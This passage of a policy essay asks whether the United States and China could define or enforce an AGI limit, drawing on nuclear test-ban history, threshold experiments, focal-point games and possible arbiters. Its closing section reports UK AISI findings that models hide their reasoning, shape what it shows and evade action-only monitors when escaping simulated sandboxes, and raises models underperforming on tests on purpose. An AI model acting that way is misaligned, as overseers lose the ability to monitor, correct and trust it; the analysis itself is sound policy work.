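| General limits (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails" are needed | Xi: AI must always stay under human control |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: humans must always be involved | Not mentioned in Xi's reported remarks on AI |

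Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, can find a target and fire without anyone approving each shot, because missiles arrive too fast for that. The gun arguably meets the statutory definition of AI and so counts as SI. The version about "any military decisions" would put the navy in breach whenever it switched the gun to automatic, unless the sailor who turned it on counts as the human involved. The version about major operations would not affect the gun. According to a headline on Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

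An earlier understanding on a narrower subject went better. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in nearly the same words in their written accounts. They did not have to define AI, because the commitment applied to any machine that might replace a person in that decision.

### A shared word can hide a disagreement

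If all AI is Super Intelligence, then a promise not to build Super Intelligence would forbid spam filters, and no government would sign it. Any real limit would have to specify which systems it covered, so the drafters would still have to choose between measured quantities and human-level AI.

The naming order also weakens the best argument for basing a treaty threshold on a well-known word, which was that both sides already recognise it. In 2025, American and Chinese officials who spoke of superintelligence would have meant roughly the same thing, but an American official who uses the term now may only be following the order.

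A shared word with two meanings can do more harm than two different words. In the second of the two games described at the beginning, state A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will too is greater than two in three. Suppose there is an even chance that B means the same thing as A by the forbidden term, and that B will otherwise build what A considers forbidden. If A knows this, it races, and its expected payoff is 30. If a joint announcement about terminology raises A's estimate to 70 per cent, A holds back, and its expected payoff is only 25, because the true chance is still even. If the two governments had kept separate words, A would have had a reason to ask what B meant.

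Treaties contain their own definitions, so negotiators could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on what a term means in the treaty, whatever officials call AI at home. Governments with different vocabularies can also agree on substance. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns of AI that might replicate itself, acquire outside resources and try to take control from humans. Hernández's list of precursors to ban overlaps closely with these warnings, although she wrote for a Western audience. Both describe what a system does, so nobody has to decide whether it is AGI.

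The new dialogue would be the natural place to work on such descriptions, and there is a precedent. In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, published a shared glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms after several years of work led by China. Arms control officials value the exercise partly because each side has to explain what it means. Unlike the deliberate ambiguity over Taiwan, it is meant to expose differences of meaning. But most of the terms described weapons and practices that already existed, and no country had to give up a weapon because of how the glossary defined a word.

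The two governments could sensibly begin by defining "incident," because they have already promised to tell each other about incidents without saying what counts as one. Stan reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would leave each government to judge what threatens it. Officials could test a definition on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, asking whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing and whether the answer would change if the agents had attacked a Chinese company. These questions are easier than defining AGI because they concern events that have already happened.

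The dialogue has less support in Washington than its name suggests. Kratsios, who is also responsible for proposing the American definition, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules on AI in Shenzhen. Agreeing on a definition isn't governance, but a government that wants no limits on AI has little reason to define what would be limited.

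The previous attempt at talks is also a reason for caution. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and the talks had not resumed when Biden left office eight months later. To agree on a definition in the new dialogue, officials will have to meet often enough to get past their prepared statements, and the talks will have to continue even if relations between the two presidents worsen.

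## Whether a limit of uncertain location can hold

The two governments might sign a ban even if the talks never produce a shared definition of AGI. Nobody has tried this with AI, but the nuclear powers have twice limited their weapons tests, once by setting a numerical limit and once by using a term they left undefined. Economists have also paid people to play games in which a group loses heavily if it crosses a threshold whose exact location nobody knows.

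### A ban that leaves "explosion" undefined

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), but the treaty doesn't define the term "nuclear explosion". According to *Article I*, part of the commentary that the Clinton administration sent to the US Senate, the United States decided at the start of the talks that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

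A definition would have had to separate explosions from several kinds of experiment that weapons laboratories carry out. In a subcritical experiment, ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium, but the chain reaction dies out. In a hydronuclear test, the chain reaction sustains itself for an instant and releases a little energy, sometimes less than the explosives around it do.

In 1994 most of the nuclear powers wanted the test ban to include an exemption that suited their own laboratories. The United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to about four pounds of TNT. Britain wanted a higher limit, Russia one of about ten tons, and France one in the hundreds of tons. In the summer of 1995 a panel of scientists advising the US government found that very small tests would add little to confidence in existing weapons. France, facing protests around the world over a last series of tests in the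 Pacific, backed a ban on explosions of any size on 10 August, and President Clinton did the same the next day. Britain, Russia and China accepted this over the following year.

Zero yield was the only limit on nuclear tests that nobody had to defend against a slightly higher one, as Schelling's account of focal points would predict. The text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't state that limit, though. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, bases the zero-yield reading on the negotiating record and Clinton's proposal.

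"Zero yield" also allows some release of nuclear energy. The American commentary lists activities that remain legal, including subcritical experiments, research reactors and laser fusion. In laser fusion, scientists fire lasers at a pellet a few millimetres wide, and the pellet releases energy extremely fast. The United States has maintained since 1975 that such a pellet isn't a nuclear explosive device, because a vessel contains the energy without damage. The negotiators could leave the general term undefined partly because they had a good idea of how it applied to borderline cases. American and Chinese officials could do something similar by agreeing on which existing AI systems a ban would allow.

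The negotiators also closed loopholes by keeping the wording general. They considered listing the places where the ban applied, such as underground and in space, but left the list out so that nobody could look for a gap in it. China wanted to keep the right to conduct underground explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering. The treaty bans these too, under the words "any other nuclear explosion", because any explosion could teach a state something of military value. MIRI's draft AI treaty likewise disregards a developer's stated purpose.

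The negotiators rejected a ban on preparing for a nuclear test, which they considered unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it left the treaty. A country that has lowered a nuclear device into a shaft learns nothing from the test until the device explodes. But a developer that has nearly finished training a forbidden system already has most of the capability the treaty was meant to prevent, so an AGI treaty could hardly leave preparations alone.

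### Tests too small to see

The treaty's monitoring network monitors vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. It can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests. Much smaller explosions are easy to confuse with mining blasts and minor earthquakes.

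A state can also muffle a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which reduces the pressure of the blast on the rock. This is called decoupling. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device in a cavity that an earlier test had made in Mississippi salt, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt. Larger tests are difficult to hide this way because they need enormous cavities. A one-kiloton test would need one about 50 metres across.

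American accusations concern tests too small for the network to detect reliably. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When journalists asked whether Russia had carried out such tests, he said only that it had the capability. The agency then stated outright that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. In 2020 the State Department repeated the charge and raised concerns about China, citing year-round activity at its Lop Nur test site and its use of containment chambers. Russia and China denied wrongdoing, and Washington published nothing that would let outsiders check the claims.

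In February 2026 the United States made its charge against China much more specific. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons, using decoupling to hide them. A colleague said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 that day. China rejected the accusation. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said the station had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but that the data could not establish their cause.

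The same measurement is consistent with very different events. The usual conversion for hard rock, which is rough at this size, puts a magnitude 2.75 explosion at only five or ten tons if rock tightly surrounds the charge. If the explosion was in a large cavity, it could have been several hundred tons. The event could also have been something other than a nuclear test.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground. The official aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

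Inspectors could settle some of these disputes by visiting the site, but only once the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, a condition that the Arms Control Association (2025) calls onerous. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that 179 states had ratified it and that the nuclear powers' voluntary moratorium on testing was in doubt. Two months later, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised inspections in Namibia (Kommersant interview with Floyd), but they still have no legal right to carry out a real one.

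American opponents of the treaty have long complained that without a definition, Russia could carry out tiny tests while the United States abstained. But China's defence is that no test took place, so a precise definition would not resolve that dispute. An AGI treaty could have both problems, because a government could deny that a system existed and then, if someone found it, argue that it wasn't AGI.

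### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Because weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

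Neither country ratified the treaty for 16 years, but both said they would respect the limit. Their dispute was over how to measure the other's tests. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude, using a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* depends on the ground. American scientists knew it well for Nevada, where hot rock deep below the surface absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits vibrations better, so a Soviet test registered a higher magnitude than an American test of the same size. If the difference is 0.35 magnitude units, applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test multiplies its estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

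American officials knew they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. Even with the right correction, a single estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. The 1974 treaty provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have helped to determine the constant, but only after ratification. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Soviet Union accused the United States of exceeding the limit too. In Arms Control Wonk's collection *The return of nuclear testing?*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. By holding up ratification, the suspicion of cheating also kept the Americans from getting data that might have eased it.

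Scientists began to get around this before their governments did. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the Soviet test site. That year the CIA also changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

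The governments then measured each other's explosions directly. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test, and in September an American team went to Kazakhstan for a Soviet one. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the Americans calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing, without having to assume how well the ground carries vibrations over long distances. Seismologists could compare their estimates with a yield that both sides had measured.

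In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements for larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it took effect that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test two months earlier.

### What kept the nuclear powers within the limits

| | Limit of 150 kilotons | Ban on all explosions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | A number | An undefined term, read as zero yield |
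| What rivals could measure from abroad | Yield, to within about a factor of two | Explosions of about 500 tons or more |
| Main accusations | Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons | Very small Russian and Chinese tests |
| Observed restraint | Tests consistent with the limit, although unratified | No confirmed test by the five original nuclear powers since 1996 |

Precise wording does not seem to be the main cause of restraint. The 150-kiloton limit was more precise than the test ban, but it led to a decade of accusations. None of the test ban's five nuclear-armed signatories has had a confirmed nuclear explosion in the 30 years since signing it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996, but none of them had signed.

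Incentives explain more. The 150-kiloton limit was high enough for both sides to go on developing weapons, so neither gave up much by keeping to it. By the 1990s the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could study its warheads with computers and subcritical experiments. A new American test would have given Russia and China an excuse to resume, and China, which had carried out only 45 tests, probably had more to learn. So far, the political damage China would suffer from testing openly has outweighed that gain. This is a self-enforcing agreement in the sense used earlier, and it works even though the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty isn't legally in force.

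In both cases the accusations concerned tests near the edge of what foreign instruments could measure. No government risked a large breach, which would have been obvious, but small ones might have happened, and nobody outside the accused governments can say for certain. Rivals could therefore enforce only a looser limit than the one they had signed, whether the signed limit was a number or a word.

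Accusations also did less damage than the earlier argument about false alarms suggests. Reagan's officials accused the Soviet Union of a likely violation but kept observing the limit themselves, because a somewhat larger Soviet test did not threaten the United States. An unproved charge can still become a reason to leave a treaty later. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were testing in secret.

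The nuclear cases are probably too encouraging as a guide to AGI, which developers would reach gradually rather than in a single event like an explosion. The 150-kiloton limit is a closer comparison because yield is a matter of degree. But yield is a physical quantity, and the two sides disagreed only about how to estimate it, much as people disagree about which test setup gives GPT-6 Astra's true score on ARC-AGI-3. Measurements from a cable in the ground could not have settled a disagreement about what "yield" meant.

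The nuclear powers also already had the weapons they most wanted, and could still deter an attack with them if they stopped testing. A state that stops short of AGI might be giving up the decisive technology itself, so it has more to gain from cheating than a government that hides a ten-ton explosion.

### Games with a hidden threshold

Laboratory experiments, unlike the treaties, can show what happens when the limit changes and the incentives stay the same, though the stakes are much smaller. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, paid 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play a game in groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change, so the results apply equally to other dangers with a threshold.

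Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, each player lost €15. Before buying chips, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding.

In the simplest version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If all ten players buy 15, each ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the others buy 15 ends up with €22.75, because the group falls short. A player therefore earns more by contributing if the others do. Eight of the ten groups reached the target, and the other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

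In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after everyone had bought their chips, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, which removes the risk and leaves each player with €30. But a player who buys only the ten cheap chips while the others buy 20 has an expected payoff of €38. If everybody reasons this way, the group buys 100 chips, the loss is practically certain, and each player gets €20.

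Nine of the ten groups bought so few chips that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth reduced its risk only to 93 per cent. Groups bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when they knew the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. The average pledge was slightly higher under uncertainty.

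Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from avoiding it. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a version in which the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided the loss. Experts disagree about both how bad it would be to cross the AGI line and where that line is. The experiment suggests that rivals could keep to a limit despite disagreeing about how bad crossing it would be, at least if every plausible outcome is bad enough, and that disagreement about where the line is would be more dangerous.

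### How much uncertainty is too much

The point at which cooperation should break down follows from the prices. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, and the group's total is already within it. One more expensive chip costs its buyer €1. It returns €0.05 directly and reduces the buyer's chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. Buying it is worthwhile if

0.05 + 15/*R* ≥ 1,

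which requires *R* to be no more than about 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
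| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, just above the predicted limit, made people more honest about their pledges, but every group still suffered the loss.

Gradual progress on defining AGI might not make a treaty effective. Two governments could discuss definitions for years and rule out the most extreme ones, yet still disagree about too wide a range of systems for the limit to restrain anyone.

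But the limit of 15.8 is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, so it rises with the loss. A loss of €95 would in theory have made the widest range tolerable too. As in the earlier worked example, governments that expected an enormous loss could tolerate much more vagueness than these students did. Nobody tested losses that large, because students could lose only the money the experimenters gave them.

Supporters of an imperfect line can cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), groups bought 77 chips on average when there was an uncertain threshold and 49 when there was none, though 77 was still far fewer than they needed.

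The students also played each game only once for real, while governments can watch each other and respond. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player started with 40 Australian dollars, could pay in up to $4 a round, and would lose 90 per cent of what was left if the group's total fell short of a threshold. The threshold was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Two further sets of groups started with the $0 to $240 range and learned halfway through that it had narrowed.

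| What players knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
| --- | --- |
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 after round 5 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 after round 5 | 61% |

Uncertainty was much less destructive in repeated play than in the single-round games, though 42 per cent is still poor odds of avoiding a catastrophe. A modest narrowing of the uncertainty again had no effect. The sharp narrowing seems to have helped, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement over 42 per cent was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the sharp warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, about $2 more per player than an equal share of $120.

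### Nature's threshold and a treaty's

In these games the wheel represents nature. The players' opinions don't affect where it stops, everyone sees the result, and nobody can appeal it. If the threshold that matters is the level of ability at which people lose control of AI, the comparison is fairly close. That level exists whatever governments call it, nobody knows where it is, and a country that goes a little further adds only a little to the danger while getting all the benefit of doing so.

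A treaty's threshold differs from the one in the experiments because a rival government decides whether to treat it as crossed. The rival may have a motive to decide one way or the other, and the accused state can argue back. The experiments don't measure the effect of such arguments, which would probably make the limit harder to hold. On the other hand, a rival can give a warning before it punishes anyone, and it can direct the punishment at the state responsible, whereas in the game, players who had bought 20 chips lost the same €15 as players who had bought none.

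Barrett and Dannenberg propose that countries do the punishing themselves. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. A clear treaty limit well below any plausible danger would give states something definite to punish, even if the true threshold remained unknown. "AGI" is a poor choice for that limit because its location is uncertain too. A cap on training compute is better, as long as it stays below the dangerous level.

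The games also leave out secrecy. Each player saw what every other player had contributed, whereas a government may not know what is running in a rival's data centre.

### When the obvious choice favours one side

A well-known word could still help if its fame led both governments to settle on the same meaning. Schelling's students could settle on Grand Central Station because none of them cared where they met, but the United States and China would care a great deal where the line was drawn. A country with the most capable models would want the line above them, and a country that was behind might want it low enough to stop the leader.

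In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested what happens to a focal point when the players' interests differ. Two anonymous players each chose X or Y and received money only if their choices matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The experimenters then changed the payments so that one player earned slightly more if both chose X and the other slightly more if both chose Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng give the results in their review of this research, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020).

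| Payments for a match | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

If the players had tossed coins, they would have matched half the time. A difference of ten cents was enough to make them match less often than that. With larger differences, most players in each role chose the letter that paid them more. In the $6 game, for example, 61 per cent of those who would gain more from X chose it, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

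Higher stakes did not solve the problem. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the test with 288 students, the letters A and B, and payments from 50 pence to £18. When both players earned the same, raising the payment for a match from £5 to £15 increased the chance of matching from 72 to 96 per cent. When one earned a fifth more than the other, the chance stayed at about 50 per cent whatever the stakes. So two governments may fail to agree even if both understand how much depends on it, if each hopes that the other will give way.

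The effect is not always so strong. In a game described by Isoni and colleagues, players claimed coins on a table and got nothing if both claimed the same one. Players tended to claim the nearer coin, which helped them agree even when the coins were worth 8 and 3, though not when they were worth 10 and 1. Pairs deciding together also found the obvious answer more often than individuals did, which is mildly encouraging because governments decide in committees. An experiment comparing players in the United States and India was less encouraging. Indians were more likely to follow a prompt towards an unequal split, while Americans responded more to a prompt towards an equal one, so the same hint may not work equally well in two countries.

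Almost all of these players had to choose without talking to each other, as diplomats can. When Isoni and other colleagues let players bargain for 90 seconds, seeing each other's claims as they changed, the players mostly divided all the money and made the shares as equal as they could. Labels and positions on the table mattered only for deciding who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. Two governments negotiating an AI limit will probably also look first for terms that burden both sides about equally. The fame of the word "AGI" would then matter much less than how far each country's best models were from the proposed limit.

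In a game from 1993, two players had to choose the same option to earn points. One option gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other reversed those amounts. Without communication, both chose the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send one non-binding message, this rose to 96 per cent. The second player accepted the smaller share because 200 points were better than nothing and only the first player could send a message. In talks between Washington and Beijing, both sides would send messages, so the result may not carry over.

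## Who could decide that the line had been crossed

The United States and China could agree on who decides whether AGI has been reached, even if they couldn't agree on where it begins. A vague treaty term can bind the parties if someone has the authority to apply it. World Trade Organization rules, for example, forbid governments to tax imports more heavily than "like" products made at home, but don't define "like". From 1995 its Appellate Body, seven people who acted as judges, worked out the meaning case by case. A country that ignored a ruling risked retaliatory tariffs, so most countries that lost changed their policies.

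The United States later refused to approve new members, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few to hear a case. In September 2020 a lower panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The US government appealed, and because the Appellate Body could not hear the appeal, the ruling never took effect.

An AGI treaty could give the decision to any of five parties, or to some combination of them.

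| Who decides | What they would need to see | Who could block them | How they could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each state, about its own systems | Its developers' records | Nobody outside | Reads the term in its own favour |
| Each state, about its rival's systems | Whatever spying and public releases turn up | Nobody, but the rival can deny the charge | False or convenient accusations |
| A joint commission | What each side hands over | Either side | Stalemate |
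| An international agency or expert panel | Models, records and staff in both countries | Governments that control its access or mandate | Loses access, or nobody enforces its findings |
| Whoever reviews the developer's proof that its system is below the line | The developer's own evidence | The developer, by withholding evidence, at the cost of its permit | Stops harmless systems or accepts weak proof |

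### Judging oneself and judging a rival

A state has the best evidence about its own AI systems but little incentive to judge them honestly. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ weapons programme for years after joining it in 1975.

Self-judgement can also go wrong without such deceit. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when its AI improves twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of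 the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In November the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought the company had already met it.

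Anthropic had set itself a numerical test and let a critic see much of the data, whereas a government judging its own compliance with an AGI ban would have a vaguer test and far more to lose.

States will judge each other's compliance whatever a treaty provides, usually on poor evidence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile's range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. American officials did not attend, saying that a static display could not prove the missile's range. The treaty ended that August. A government that demonstrated a mediocre AI model to a sceptical rival would get a similar response, because the rival could say that the model was performing below its ability or that the government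 had a better one hidden.

### A joint commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their treaty on missile defences and their interim agreement on long-range missiles. Each side sent a commissioner and advisers, who met privately in Geneva at least twice a year and published nothing unless both sides consented. The commissioners could reach agreements but could not rule against either side.

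In the 1970s this worked fairly well. In 1973 American officials noticed new silos at Soviet missile bases and worried that the silos would hold extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were launch control posts, and later intelligence convinced the Americans. The Soviet side complained about shelters over American silos that hid the work from satellites, and the United States eventually reduced their size by almost half. The missile defence treaty also barred both countries from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", roughly meaning against long-range missiles, and in 1978 the commissioners agreed on what that vague term covered.

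The commissioners failed to resolve a dispute over a radar. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. Everyone could see the building, so the dispute was about its purpose. Soviet officials said that it was for tracking objects in space, and the commissioners could not settle the question while one side denied the violation. The Soviet foreign minister admitted it in 1989, under a different leadership.

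An AI commission could clear up misunderstandings before politicians accused anyone in public, and build a list of agreed cases. But either side could block a finding by refusing to agree or to hand over records. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted about six years, roughly as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

### An agency or a panel of experts

An agency with its own inspectors could reach a finding over the accused state's objection, if the inspectors could get in. That would depend partly on the voting rules for inspections. Under the nuclear test ban, which is not yet in force, an on-site inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection demanded by one member state goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. The second rule makes it much harder for an accused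 state's allies to block an inspection, though no government has ever demanded one under it.

Even if an agency finds a breach, the state responsible may go unpunished. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and the next month Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The United States and China also have vetoes, so either could block its own punishment if an AI agency had to take findings to the Security Council. The drafters could instead let each state suspend its own obligations once the agency had found a breach, much as a trade arbiter can authorise retaliation.

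*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how treaties might govern AI agents, also considers writing special rules of interpretation into such treaties and setting up bodies to adjudicate. The judges would have to understand frontier AI, and many people who do have worked for the companies they would be judging. OpenAI and Microsoft's panel never faced this problem because it was never used.

### Making the developer prove its case

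A treaty could instead require a developer to show that its system is below the line before continuing work on it. This would be less strict than MIRI's presumption, which a developer could not rebut. It would also give developers a reason to collect evidence that an arbiter would otherwise have to get from them.

A review that METR (2026) published in May illustrates how the rule might work. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. The reviewers objected to the company's small staff survey, in which it had counted one missing answer as a no. They would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of their own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. Under a strict burden of proof, Anthropic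 would have lost even though the reviewers thought its conclusion was right. That would be acceptable if the alternative were a missed catastrophe, and the company could have come back with a better survey.

The rule also changes which of two rivals gains from a deadlock. If a system is legal until both countries agree that it is AGI, the accused country can block a ruling. If it is illegal until both agree that it is not AGI, the accuser can block one. The United States could then hold up every Chinese model, and China could hold up every American one. Each would have some reason to be moderate, since the other could retaliate, but a country that was behind would lose less from a freeze and might welcome one.

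### Capabilities that are harder to measure

Any of these arbiters would need to know what a system can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

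*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original time horizon chart showed the length of tasks AI could complete doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On one open-ended task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. On another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Software can check a program or a proof, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good, and American and Chinese judges might disagree.

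The measurements have wide margins of error even for software tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR often estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

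Suppose a treaty forbade any system with a horizon above 24 hours. The true horizon of Opus 4.6 could be as low as 5.3 hours or as high as 66, so an accuser could not prove a breach and its developer could not prove compliance. The verdict would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An arbiter could therefore estimate how fast AI was improving with some confidence, but would be less certain whether it had reached a given threshold.

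Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A state accused of crossing the line on the basis of benchmarks would cite the internal figures in its defence.

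Testers can also learn a lot by watching how a model works, but this is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, defines "monitorability" as how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling, when asked to, what their reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

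An arbiter would thus find it harder to tell whether a model that failed a test had tried to pass it. OpenAI's proposal has an additional problem, because its first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor models, and the tools an arbiter would use to judge this are becoming less reliable.

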